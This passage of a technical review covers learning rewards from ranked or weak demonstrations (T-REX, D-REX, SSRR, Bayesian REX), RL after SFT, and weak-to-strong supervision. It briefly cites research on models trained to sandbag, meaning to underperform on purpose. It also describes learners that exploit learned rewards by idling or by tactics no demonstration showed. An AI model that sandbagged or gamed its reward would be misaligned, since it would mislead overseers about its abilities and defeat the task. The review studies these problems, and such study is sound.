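| Walk backwards for 100 seconds | −100 m | −100 | 100 | 300 |

With the reward "go further", the robot learns to run and does far better than its best demonstration. With "stay alive longer", running and standing earn the same reward, but standing is easier to learn and less likely to end in a fall, so the optimiser is likely to produce a robot that goes nowhere, which is worse than the worst demonstration. With the third reward, the optimiser produces a robot that walks backwards.

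One run of a different kind would help to choose between these rewards, though more runs of the same kind would not. If the person adds a recording of the robot standing still for four seconds and ranks it last, the total loss rises to 1.24 for "go further" and to 7.24 for "stay alive longer", so "go further" fits the rankings better.

T-REX's snippets add to the ambiguity because, in most of the experiments, the two snippets in a pair were equally long. Adding a constant to the reward for every step then raises both totals by the same amount and leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine whether an extra step should raise or lower the total. For the Atari games, the researchers also passed the learned reward through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, so every extra step earned a positive reward.

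### What T-REX achieved

For the main Atari tests, the demonstrations came from partly trained RL agents. The researchers ranked 12 playthroughs by their true scores, then hid the score from the reward network and the learner. The imitation method in the table also received only the screen images, so it had to infer the demonstrator's actions.

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
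| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and scored more than twice as high in four. These figures come from the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, so a typical run may do worse.

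Some of the successes are also weak evidence that the network learned the goal of the game. In Q*bert, the predicted returns matched the true scores poorly. The learner got its huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that no demonstration showed. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games, and the learner still lost on average, though by less than the demonstrators.

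On simulated robots, T-REX's results depended on the robot's body. With HalfCheetah's worst set of demonstrations, the longest of which covered 12.5 units, T-REX travelled 46.9. With the best set, it travelled 143.4 units, against 89.9 for the best demonstration. Hopper, a one-legged robot, reached 15.8 units after training on demonstrations of at most 8.0, almost matching the 15.9 that RL achieved with the true reward. But Ant travelled only 7.3 units with T-REX, even though its better set of demonstrations included a run of 54.6. RL with the true reward reached 182.2, so the problem was the learned reward, and the researchers found that it tracked the true one less closely for Ant.

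The learner didn't always find a different way of moving. HalfCheetah crawled in its worst demonstrations, and when trained with T-REX it also crawled, but faster. All the robots also received a standard penalty for using too much force, which added a little human knowledge about what is bad.

Brown and colleagues then tried demonstrations by human novices, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. But it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360. Like Hero, these games involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals. *SPLASH!* (2025) also names Hero and Montezuma's Revenge as long games for which T-REX struggles to learn a good reward. A sum of rewards for individual screens may suit such games poorly, because an action such as picking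 up an object may help only much later.

### How many ranking errors it can tolerate

On Hopper, the researchers randomly swapped neighbouring runs in the ranking and found that T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. Rankings based only on time also worked on most tasks. For these, the researchers recorded an agent as it learned and assumed that later runs were better, so no one had to rank the runs.

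They also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, and labelled each pair with the most common of six judgements. Between 59% and 88% of the labels were right, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where 59% of the labels were right, its score fell from 587 with perfect rankings to almost zero. In Beam Rider, where 63% were right, it scored slightly higher than with perfect rankings. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't predict whether the method will work. It probably also matters which pairs people get wrong, since confusing two similar runs should do less damage than ranking a terrible run above a good one.

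### D-REX and the conditions for beating a demonstrator

Rankings take effort to collect, and many recordings have none. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, produce them automatically with a method called D-REX:

1. Train an imitator on the demonstrations.
2. Make it replace some of its actions with random ones, at several noise levels.
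3. Rank the resulting runs by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, then use RL to maximise it.

This assumes that the imitator is clearly better than random behaviour and gets steadily worse as noise increases. The ranking then shows what is lost as skill declines, and the learner tries to get more of it.

The paper also proves when a learned reward is good enough to beat the demonstrator. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward in any situation, and γ the discount factor, which makes a reward t steps away count for γ^t of its value. Let g be the largest difference between the learner and the best possible policy in the total of any one feature, with feature weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The learner is certain to beat the demonstrator if

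J(best) − J(demonstrator) > g + 2e/(1 − γ).

The proof shows that the learner falls short of the best policy by at most the right-hand side. If the demonstrator falls short by more than that, the learner must do better than the demonstrator.

Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point and γ is 0.99, so the largest possible return is 100. With g = 1 and e = 0.01, the right-hand side is 3, and the learner is certain to beat any demonstrator whose return is more than 3 points below the best achievable. With e = 0.1, the right-hand side is 21. With e = 0.5, it is 101, which is larger than any possible gap, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A learner may still beat the demonstrator when the condition isn't met.

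The guarantee is easiest to satisfy when the demonstrator is bad. The proof also covers a learner that starts better than its demonstrators. If we replace J(demonstrator) with the learner's own starting return, the inequality gives a condition under which training on the learned reward must improve the learner. A learner close to the best possible return needs an extremely accurate reward, however poor the demonstrations were. The reward must also be accurate in situations that no demonstration reached, because e covers every situation. In the walking example, the reward "stay alive longer" is exactly right for every second of the recorded runs but wrong by a full point for every second of standing still.

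The paper shows that, under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would eliminate 99% of them. But comparisons between similar runs provide much of the same information. The three comparisons between walking runs eliminated none of the three rewards.

### How much of the gain is just survival?

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. Its return was 973 on HalfCheetah and 2,072 on Hopper, compared with 188 and 1,168 for the best demonstrations. It did worse only on Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. As with T-REX, the D-REX scores are the best of three training runs.

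To check that the learned reward was more than a bonus for staying alive, the researchers trained another agent whose only reward was one point per step.

| Game | Best demonstration | One point per step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801 |
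| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,123 |

The survival bonus alone beat the best demonstration in three games without using any information from the demonstrations, so outperforming a weak demonstrator in those games is poor evidence that a method has inferred the demonstrator's goal. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests because an agent can keep those games going indefinitely by doing nothing. D-REX scored well in both, while the survival bonus failed.

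But D-REX had some help with this problem. Brown and colleagues found that, without it, the learned reward was often slightly positive just for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting points. They fixed this by adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranking them at the bottom, like the recording of the robot standing still. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task, since doing nothing might be best in a very dangerous situation.

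### SSRR models how fast performance falls

A ranking records which run is better but not by how much. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show why this is a problem for D-REX. Take three runs with increasing noise and predicted returns R_1, R_2 and R_3, and hold the first and last fixed. The part of the loss that depends on the middle run is

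ln(1 + exp(−(R_1 − R_2))) + ln(1 + exp(−(R_2 − R_3))),

which is lowest when the two gaps are equal. The middle run therefore ends up halfway between the others, whether the noise levels were 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%. A run with 1% noise should be almost as good as one with none.

When the researchers added noise to well-trained agents on ten tasks, performance usually followed an S-shaped curve, whose position and steepness depended on the task. Their method, SSRR, uses this shape. It first applies an existing IRL method to the demonstrations to get a rough policy and a rough reward. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward and fits the curve

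S(η) = c / ( 1 + exp(−k(η − x)) ) + y,

where η is the noise level and c, k, x and y are the fitted numbers. Finally, it trains a new reward to make each run's total match the curve, by minimising the squared difference between them. The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward. The researchers also add noise while learning the rough reward, so that it covers more of the situations that noisy runs reach.

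| Robot | Average demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 (49% better) | 2,853 (163% better) |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 (39% better) | 3,298 (192% better) |
| Ant | 1,157 | 2,185 (89% better) | 3,944 (241% better) |

The figures above are calculated from the returns in the paper's results table. The introduction instead gives SSRR's improvement on Ant as 141% and swaps D-REX's percentages for Hopper and Ant. For both methods, the researchers learned five rewards and trained a policy on the one that best matched the true reward, a choice that someone without access to the true reward couldn't make.

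They also taught a real robot arm a topspin table-tennis shot from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations. The arm succeeded 75% of the time with SSRR, compared with 20% with the IRL method that SSRR started from. Its successful shots were 32% faster than the demonstrations and had more spin, but the speed comparison leaves out its misses.

*SPLASH!* objects that choosing the curve's shape in advance may bias the learned reward. A sigmoid also can only describe how performance falls from the imitator's level to random behaviour. It includes no measurements above the imitator's level, so any improvement still relies on the reward network extrapolating correctly.

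### Keeping many possible rewards

T-REX and its successors choose one reward even when many fit the rankings. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) instead sample many rewards, and those that explain the rankings better appear more often. Their method, Bayesian REX, first learns a set of features, then holds them fixed and varies only their weights. It adds up each run's features only once, so a laptop can generate 100,000 possible rewards in about five minutes.

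The experiment used 100 grid worlds, each with 36 squares and four known features. Bayesian REX learned from random walks ranked by their true returns. For comparison, Bayesian IRL, which assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, learned from either perfect demonstrations or poor ones. The table shows how far the resulting policies fell short of the best possible return.

| Method and data | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 30 runs |
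|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, perfect demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, poor demonstrations | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random walks | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Ten ranked random walks were as useful as ten perfect demonstrations, but two ranked walks were less useful than perfect demonstrations because they provide only one comparison. Adding more poor demonstrations barely helped the method that treated them as good. This is the clearest evidence that ranking can make up for bad behaviour in the demonstrations, although the grid worlds had only four features, the method knew all of them, and every ranking was correct.

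Sampling many possible rewards also shows when their predictions differ. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing for almost 100,000 steps had an average predicted return of 102.5, well above the 57.6 of a policy that played properly, although its true score was 0. But some of the sampled rewards gave it a very low predicted return. Its 5th percentile, which 95% of the predictions exceeded, was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the policy that played properly.

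Choosing policies by their 5th percentile would have avoided this mistake but caused another in Breakout. There, a policy that scored 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, compared with 1.0 for doing nothing. The best demonstration scored only 32, so the data contained little evidence about how to value such good play. In Seaquest, doing nothing had a high value even at the 5th percentile.

In both games, adding more rankings corrected the problem. For Breakout, Brown and colleagues added one run by the strong policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one run of doing nothing, ranked below them. The strong policy's 5th percentile rose to 289 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. Ranking what the optimiser produces can therefore be much more informative than collecting more of the original demonstrations, but it requires a judge who can recognise play that is far better than any of them.

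### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods learn rewards from poor data in other ways, but they still depend on what the data covers. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) tested a method on robot tasks where the demonstrator only gestured toward a goal and never picked anything up. On a scale of how close the object got to its goal, the learner scored 0.82, RL with the true reward scored 0.90, and the imitation methods scored zero or less. When the training data for the reward missed regions that the policy might explore, the method sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit without doing the task.

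*TROFI* (2025) uses T-REX's loss to learn a reward from the ranked part of a fixed set of recordings, then scores the rest with that reward. This provides the rewards that offline RL needs when the recordings don't include any.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the ranking with a user-supplied limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. Their method keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. They prove that the method can recover rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy, as long as the demonstrations cover enough different behaviour. They also construct cases in which a T-REX-style ranking keeps a fixed error while their method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

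Their approach can also use demonstrators who are equally good at different things, which a strict ranking can't express. But it relies on the stated limits being true, and may discard the correct reward if a user overestimates a demonstrator. A reward that is the same for everything also satisfies any set of limits, because it makes every policy optimal, so the method needs further rules to choose a useful reward from those that remain.

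None of these studies tests a learner that was already better than its demonstrators. In principle, RL on a correct reward has an advantage over imitation for such a learner, because it doesn't pull the learner down to the demonstrators' level. But the learner starts where the ranked data provides the least information about what is good.

### The same loss in language models

Preference training for language models uses the same pairwise loss. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to train Atari agents from human comparisons in 2017, two years before T-REX. For a language model, the reward network usually scores a whole answer instead of adding up rewards for separate moments. The scores of the preferred and rejected answers replace R_j and R_i in T-REX's loss.

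Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarisation reward this way, and part of their models' lead over the human reference summaries came from writing longer ones. If the better summaries in a set of comparisons also tend to be longer, either informativeness or length can explain people's choices, much as either distance or survival time could explain the robot's ranking. Comparing a short, informative summary with a long, empty one would separate the two explanations if people judged the pair correctly, but collecting more pairs of the same kind would not.

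## Does reinforcement learning undo a bad start from weak demonstrations?

Engineers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with RL on the model's own attempts. If RL repairs the damage from imitation, weak demonstrations do little harm beyond the time lost. The experiments suggest that RL can repair copied errors when the reward is correct, but it is less reliable at restoring methods the model has stopped using.

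Most of the language-model studies use a form of RL called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often eight. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

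Imitation lowered the quiz learner's accuracy from 90% to 70%. At 70%, about 94% of its groups of attempts contain both right and wrong answers, so RL still gets a training signal from most of them. For a learner that is right once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups contain both.

### Wrong solutions, then RL

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) deliberately gave a small base model, OLMo-2-1B, a bad start on the GSM8K maths problems. They identified six common kinds of error, such as multiplying instead of dividing, in 601 wrong solutions from an early RL run. A program then inserted these errors into correct GSM8K solutions and carried the consequences through to the final answer.

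The researchers varied the kind of error, its position, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. Including one fully correct set for comparison, this gave 361 versions of the training data. They ran SFT on each version, followed by GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The scores below count a question as solved if the model gets it right in at least one of two attempts.

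| Examples used before RL | Score after SFT | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| GSM8K solutions, all corrupted (average) | 13.80% | About 60% |
| Eight short sums with wrong answers | – | 69.30% |

SFT on the corrupted solutions made the model worse than it was before training, when it solved 21.99% of the problems with a single attempt. RL then removed almost all of the difference between good and bad examples. After SFT, the model trained on the worst corrupted set scored 43.57 points below the one trained on the correct set, but the largest gap after RL was 1.83 points. Across all the versions, a model's score after SFT barely predicted its score after RL.

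A score of 13.80% in two attempts corresponds to about 7% in one. If every question were equally hard, a group of eight answers would include a right one about 45% of the time, which is enough for RL to learn from. The worst set is harder to explain because it left the model with almost no right answers. On average, though, the most damaging corruption left the reasoning correct and changed only the final answer. A model trained on such examples may still be able to solve the problem, so RL would mainly have to correct the final answer.

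The eight short sums taught no useful arithmetic; one example of the type gives 655 plus 115 as 26. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model the form of a solution and RL taught it to reason. The scoring probably exaggerates how much the examples helped, because it accepts only answers that follow a particular marker, and the model trained without SFT formatted its work poorly. With 32 attempts per question, that model solved 80.1%, and starting with examples added less than ten percentage points.

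Some harm may have lasted in the same experiment. Training on thousands of correct GSM8K solutions led to a lower final score than training on eight sums with wrong answers, and the final score was about the same whether the GSM8K solutions were correct or corrupted. So RL seems to have undone the effect of the errors but not some other effect of copying so many solutions. The researchers suspect that the longer training narrowed the range of approaches RL then explored. However, training on eight sums with correct answers led to a final score of only 60.93%, which doesn't fit this pattern.

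These results come from one model with a billion parameters, one dataset and a reward that was always correct. Larger models and harder problems could behave differently. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* provides some related evidence. In that paper, training on weak demonstrations and then with RL restored performance in models trained to underperform, although neither step was reliable alone.

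Demonstration quality also mattered little in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, Prefix-RFT, uses demonstrations during RL instead of before it. For one attempt in each group, the student continues from the opening of a demonstration. If the finished solution scores above the group's average, training makes that opening more probable. Of the demonstrated tokens, the method trains on only the 20% where the student is least certain what comes next.

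The student model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 39.8 on maths tests with demonstrations from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40.6 with demonstrations from a 32-billion-parameter model. It averaged 31.9 with ordinary SFT and 30.0 with RL alone. The choice of demonstrator mattered more on the hardest problems. On two years of AIME, the student scored 15.9 and 12.6 with the small demonstrator, and 18.1 and 15.3 with the large one.

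Both demonstrators had learned from the same strong model, DeepSeek-R1, so the smaller one may not have been a weak teacher for this student. Prefix-RFT can also reject an opening that leads to a wrong answer, whereas ordinary SFT copies such an opening and leaves the later RL stage to correct it.

### Does a strong model do better without demonstrations?

The best-known model to skip demonstrations is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went from pretraining straight to RL. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) credits it with showing that RL can produce strong reasoning without SFT, and says that research then shifted towards RL. The argument for skipping demonstrations is that they teach a model one way to reason and may make it less likely to find others.

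R1-Zero's success shows that a strong base model can manage without demonstrations, but not that demonstrations would have harmed it. DeepSeek's R1 did use SFT before RL. According to Misra and colleagues, one reason to do SFT first is that models trained without it don't always write comprehensible reasoning.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), makes the stronger claim that SFT before RL can become harmful when the base model is already strong. It cites the 2025 study by Yu, He and colleagues, which has the same first author. Yu, He and colleagues trained four models that can read images, using GRPO and a variant called DAPO. The table shows how much the final maths score changed when SFT came first.

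| Base model | Score before training | Change with GRPO | Change with DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | +3.3 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | +4.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | +1.0 | −0.1 |

The benefit clearly shrinks as the base model gets stronger, which matches the description in the 2025 study. A fall of 0.1 points is poor evidence of harm. SFT also reduced a different problem, in which RL kept raising the reward on training questions while accuracy on new ones fell.

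These demonstrations were unlikely to do much damage because they came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself and a larger model in the same family, and the researchers had filtered them. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when a strong model first copies weak or unfamiliar solutions. The survey cites two other studies of image-reading models that are less favourable to SFT. In one, SFT impaired later RL, and in the other, RL alone could beat several combinations of SFT and RL.

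Huang and colleagues found a much larger loss in their programming experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on solutions by GPT-5.4 and scored it on three sets of programming problems.

| Training | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | Coder1 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.359 | 0.378 | 0.108 |
| SFT | 0.063 | 0.044 | 0.007 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.500 | 0.447 | 0.316 |
| RL only | 0.613 | 0.649 | 0.404 |

RL more than recovered the performance lost to SFT, but the model still ended well below the one trained without SFT. The demonstrator was far stronger than the student, so weak demonstrations can't explain the gap. It might come from the demonstrator's way of working, which was unfamiliar to the student, or from a fault in the training software.

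Such faults had already distorted other comparisons. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, investigated several methods that blend SFT and RL into one stage. Their developers had reported that blending beats doing SFT first and RL afterwards. Limozin and colleagues found two bugs in software that many of these teams had used for the SFT they compared against:

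- To save memory, training software processes a batch of examples in pieces and adds up the resulting updates. In some configurations of a library called DeepSpeed, only the first piece reached the optimiser, and the software silently dropped the rest.
- Another program, OpenRLHF, gave each piece of a batch equal weight even when some contained far more text than others.

Fixing both bugs raised the average score after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0. The blended methods ran on software without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug had weakened only the method they were compared against. After the fixes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.0 on six maths tests with SFT followed by RL, and 53.2 with the best blended method. The gap was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 43.7 with SFT followed by RL and 21.5 with the best blended method. Llama is weaker at maths, and SFT let it start RL with about 60% of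 the maximum reward, while the blended methods started near zero.

In the corrected runs, Qwen scored 24.6 on GPQA after SFT on maths, about what guessing among four options would give. RL on maths problems then raised this to 40.6. In Huang and colleagues' earlier comparison, which used the same model and data, SFT followed by RL left GPQA at 24.2, against 40.4 for RL alone. Much of this apparent lasting harm may have come from the faulty SFT. The programming experiment used the same training recipe as their maths experiments, so its SFT may have had the same faults.

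Limozin and colleagues compared the two-stage method with blended methods, not with RL alone. Their demonstrations were DeepSeek-R1 solutions that had passed a check for correct answers. Their result supports doing SFT before RL when the demonstrations are good, but gives little evidence about weak ones.

### Methods that RL no longer tries

RL can only reinforce what the model tries. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, show how imitation can stop a model from trying something useful. In the simplest setting, the imitator gives each action the probability

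number of times the demonstrator took it / number of times the situation appears in the data.

Suppose the demonstrator makes a crucial move 10% of the time in some situation, and the data includes that situation ten times. There is a 35% chance that the move never appears in the data. If it doesn't appear, the imitator gives it a probability of zero, so it never tries the move during RL and never learns that it works.

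Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that RL cannot always undo a bad start from imitation. They construct tasks where, with too few demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy limited to the imitator's actions can match the demonstrator. In the worst case, RL on the imitator's own attempts cannot learn a near-optimal policy or even match the demonstrator, however many attempts it uses.

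Language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability can have much the same effect.

Random exploration would bring such actions back, but it also adds mistakes in situations the imitator already handles well. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add randomness where the data is thin. If there are A possible actions, their formula for the simple setting is

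(number of times the demonstrator took the action + 1) / (number of times the situation appears + A).

With four possible actions and ten recordings, an action that never appears gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. With 1,000 recordings, it gets about 0.1%. A mixture of this policy and the ordinary imitator provably has the same kind of performance guarantee as ordinary imitation, while still trying the demonstrator's rarer actions.

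For robots, whose movements vary continuously, the researchers train several predictors on resampled versions of the demonstrations. Where the predictors disagree, the researchers add more noise to the demonstrated actions before training the imitator. In one test, they had the robot practise 2,000 times in simulation, trained a critic on the results, and used the critic to choose the best of several proposed actions.

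| Task | Ordinary imitation | Same noise everywhere | Noise where data is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 68.1% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Can | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
| Square | 54.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |

Targeted noise gave the highest success rate on each task, though its lead on Square is within the margin of error. On two of the tasks, adding the same noise everywhere provided more than half the gain. With only 1,000 practice attempts, adding noise everywhere also beat targeted noise on Can, by 77.9% to 75.0%.

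This method protects the demonstrator's rare actions, but not better methods that only the learner had.

Imitation can also introduce methods that RL would not have found. Huang and colleagues collected 256 maths problems that RL had struggled to solve. After SFT, a model solved 85% of them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 14% after RL. The SFT model had trained on demonstrations for these problems, so its score partly reflects memory. On new competition problems, SFT reduced the share the model could solve given a very large number of attempts. Huang and colleagues think this may be because SFT made the model's solutions less varied.

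### A penalty for moving away from the imitation

Even when the model still tries the right action, the RL objective may penalise it for using that action often. Early RL updates can ruin a policy, so engineers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the SFT policy. The learner then maximises its average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the SFT policy, where λ sets the penalty's strength. This is the same trade-off as in advantage weighting, with the SFT policy in place of the demonstrators. For a single choice, the best policy again multiplies each action's probability under the SFT policy by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

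In the quiz, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The table shows the accuracy RL reaches if training continues to its limit, for each choice of the penalty's reference policy.

| Penalty strength λ | Penalty refers to the copy of the tutor (70%) | Penalty refers to the original learner (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 94% |
| 1 | 86% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

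If the copy is the reference, even unlimited RL with a perfect reward restores the learner's original 90% only when λ is below about 0.74. Using the original learner as the reference avoids this problem.

A consistent error is harder to fix than an occasional one. If the copy answers some type of question correctly only 0.1% of the time, RL raises this to about 0.3% when the penalty strength λ is 1, and to 96% when λ is 0.1. Misra and colleagues used a weak penalty of 0.01, which may partly explain why their model recovered so completely. DAPO has no such penalty.

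Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations* that, for longer tasks in which the reward depends only on the situation, a penalty that keeps the KL divergence small also keeps the improvement small. This limit works like the two-sided limit on an imitator's return. They tested different penalty strengths on two simulated walkers, a robot arm that reaches for a target, and an aircraft that must hold a given attitude.

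| Penalty strength λ | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Robot arm (0 is best) | Aircraft, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4,967 | 1,673 | −42.7 | 16.9% |
| 1 | 5,709 | 2,619 | −41.6 | 16.4% |
| 0.1 | 6,690 | 2,642 | −10.4 | 22.5% |
| 0.01 | 7,392 | 2,047 | −2.9 | 36.2% |
| 0.001 | 7,411 | 1,626 | −3.0 | 38.3% |

On the robot arm and the aircraft, a strong penalty prevented almost all improvement. But Hopper, which falls easily, did best with a fairly strong penalty. With the weakest penalty, its results varied widely and were on average no better than imitation. Reducing the penalty weight λ to 0.0001 also lowered the aircraft's success rate, to 26.8%. So removing the penalty isn't a reliable solution.

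Gong and colleagues instead improve the penalty's reference policy. After a round of RL, they record the new policy's attempts and use them to replace worse demonstrations. They then train a new imitator and run RL again, using that imitator as the reference. After two rounds, Hopper scored 3,045 and the aircraft succeeded 54% of the time, both better than the results of any single round in the table. The robot arm scored −5.3, worse than it did after one round with a weaker penalty.

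Poor demonstrations still had an effect after RL with no penalty. In the Hopper and aircraft tasks, policies that had imitated better demonstrations also performed better after RL. The improved set of aircraft demonstrations was more than twice as large as the original, so quality alone may not explain the difference in that task.

Misra and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their model, OLMo, finished at about the same level whether its examples were right or wrong. This may be because OLMo had learned some arithmetic in pretraining and could fall back on it, while the simulated robots had learned everything from the demonstrations. A model that is already better than its demonstrators is more like OLMo, because it also has earlier knowledge to fall back on, as long as imitation hasn't made its better methods too rare for RL to find.

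## Why does a strong model trained on a weak model's labels sometimes beat it?

A pretrained model already has knowledge of its own, and it can keep some of that knowledge even when it is trained to imitate inaccurate labels. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels a set of examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. Researchers use this to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, with the small model standing in for the people. The larger model often ends up more accurate than the small one, but this doesn't prove that the training helped, because the larger model may have been more accurate to begin with.

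### Measuring the gain

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR). It compares the trained student with its teacher and with a ceiling, the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

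The formula leaves out the student's score before training. If that score was 50%, training on the weak labels raised it by 20 points. If it was 75%, training on them lowered it by five points, and the student would have had a PGR of 0.75 without that training.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report all four scores in *Trust Functions*. In one of their tests, the teacher, OLMo2-1B, scored 43.1% on multiple-choice questions. The student, OLMo2-13B, scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on the teacher's answers and 81.2% after training on correct ones. The performance gap recovered (PGR) after training on the teacher's answers is 0.83, but the untrained student's would have been 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained score, which shows that the teacher's answers produced only 12% of the improvement that correct answers did.

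A model's score before training can understate its ability. In the same study, every untrained model scored 0% on chess puzzles under the test's rules, so part of any later gain may have come from learning the answer format.

A gain on one test can also hide a loss on another. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, ordinary distillation from a small maths expert raised a student's score on GPQA from 38.9 to 54.4, above the expert's 51.8. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the student fell from 26.3 to 25.9, close to the expert's 26.0. That 0.4-point drop could easily be chance, though the paper attributes it to the student picking up the expert's limitations.

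### The original experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The tasks were answering yes-or-no questions converted from 22 language datasets, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred.

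| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training through a chain of intermediate models |
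| Preferred replies | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the conversations without their ratings |

Strong models beat the weak models that labeled their training data in almost every pairing. But the worst results were in predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that feedback from human-level supervisors may not be enough for much more capable models.

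The confidence loss mixes the teacher's label with the student's own prediction, rounded to a definite yes or no. For the largest students, the student's prediction eventually gets a weight of 0.75. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 20% and the student favours "yes". The training target is then

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100% = 80%,

so the student trains towards its own answer even though the teacher disagrees. This helps if the student is usually right when they disagree, but it also reinforces the student's confident mistakes. On some datasets it did little or made the results worse, including ones where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

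All the models in the chess experiments had seen chess games in pretraining and could attempt the puzzles before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on labels from much weaker teachers, some students scored lower than they had before. Models fine-tuned on correct answers to easy puzzles improved on average, so bad labels, rather than fine-tuning itself, seem to have made capable models worse. The paper shows the size of the drop only in a graph.

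Even with correct labels, the models trained on easy puzzles did no better on puzzles rated above 2000 than before training, and sometimes did slightly worse.

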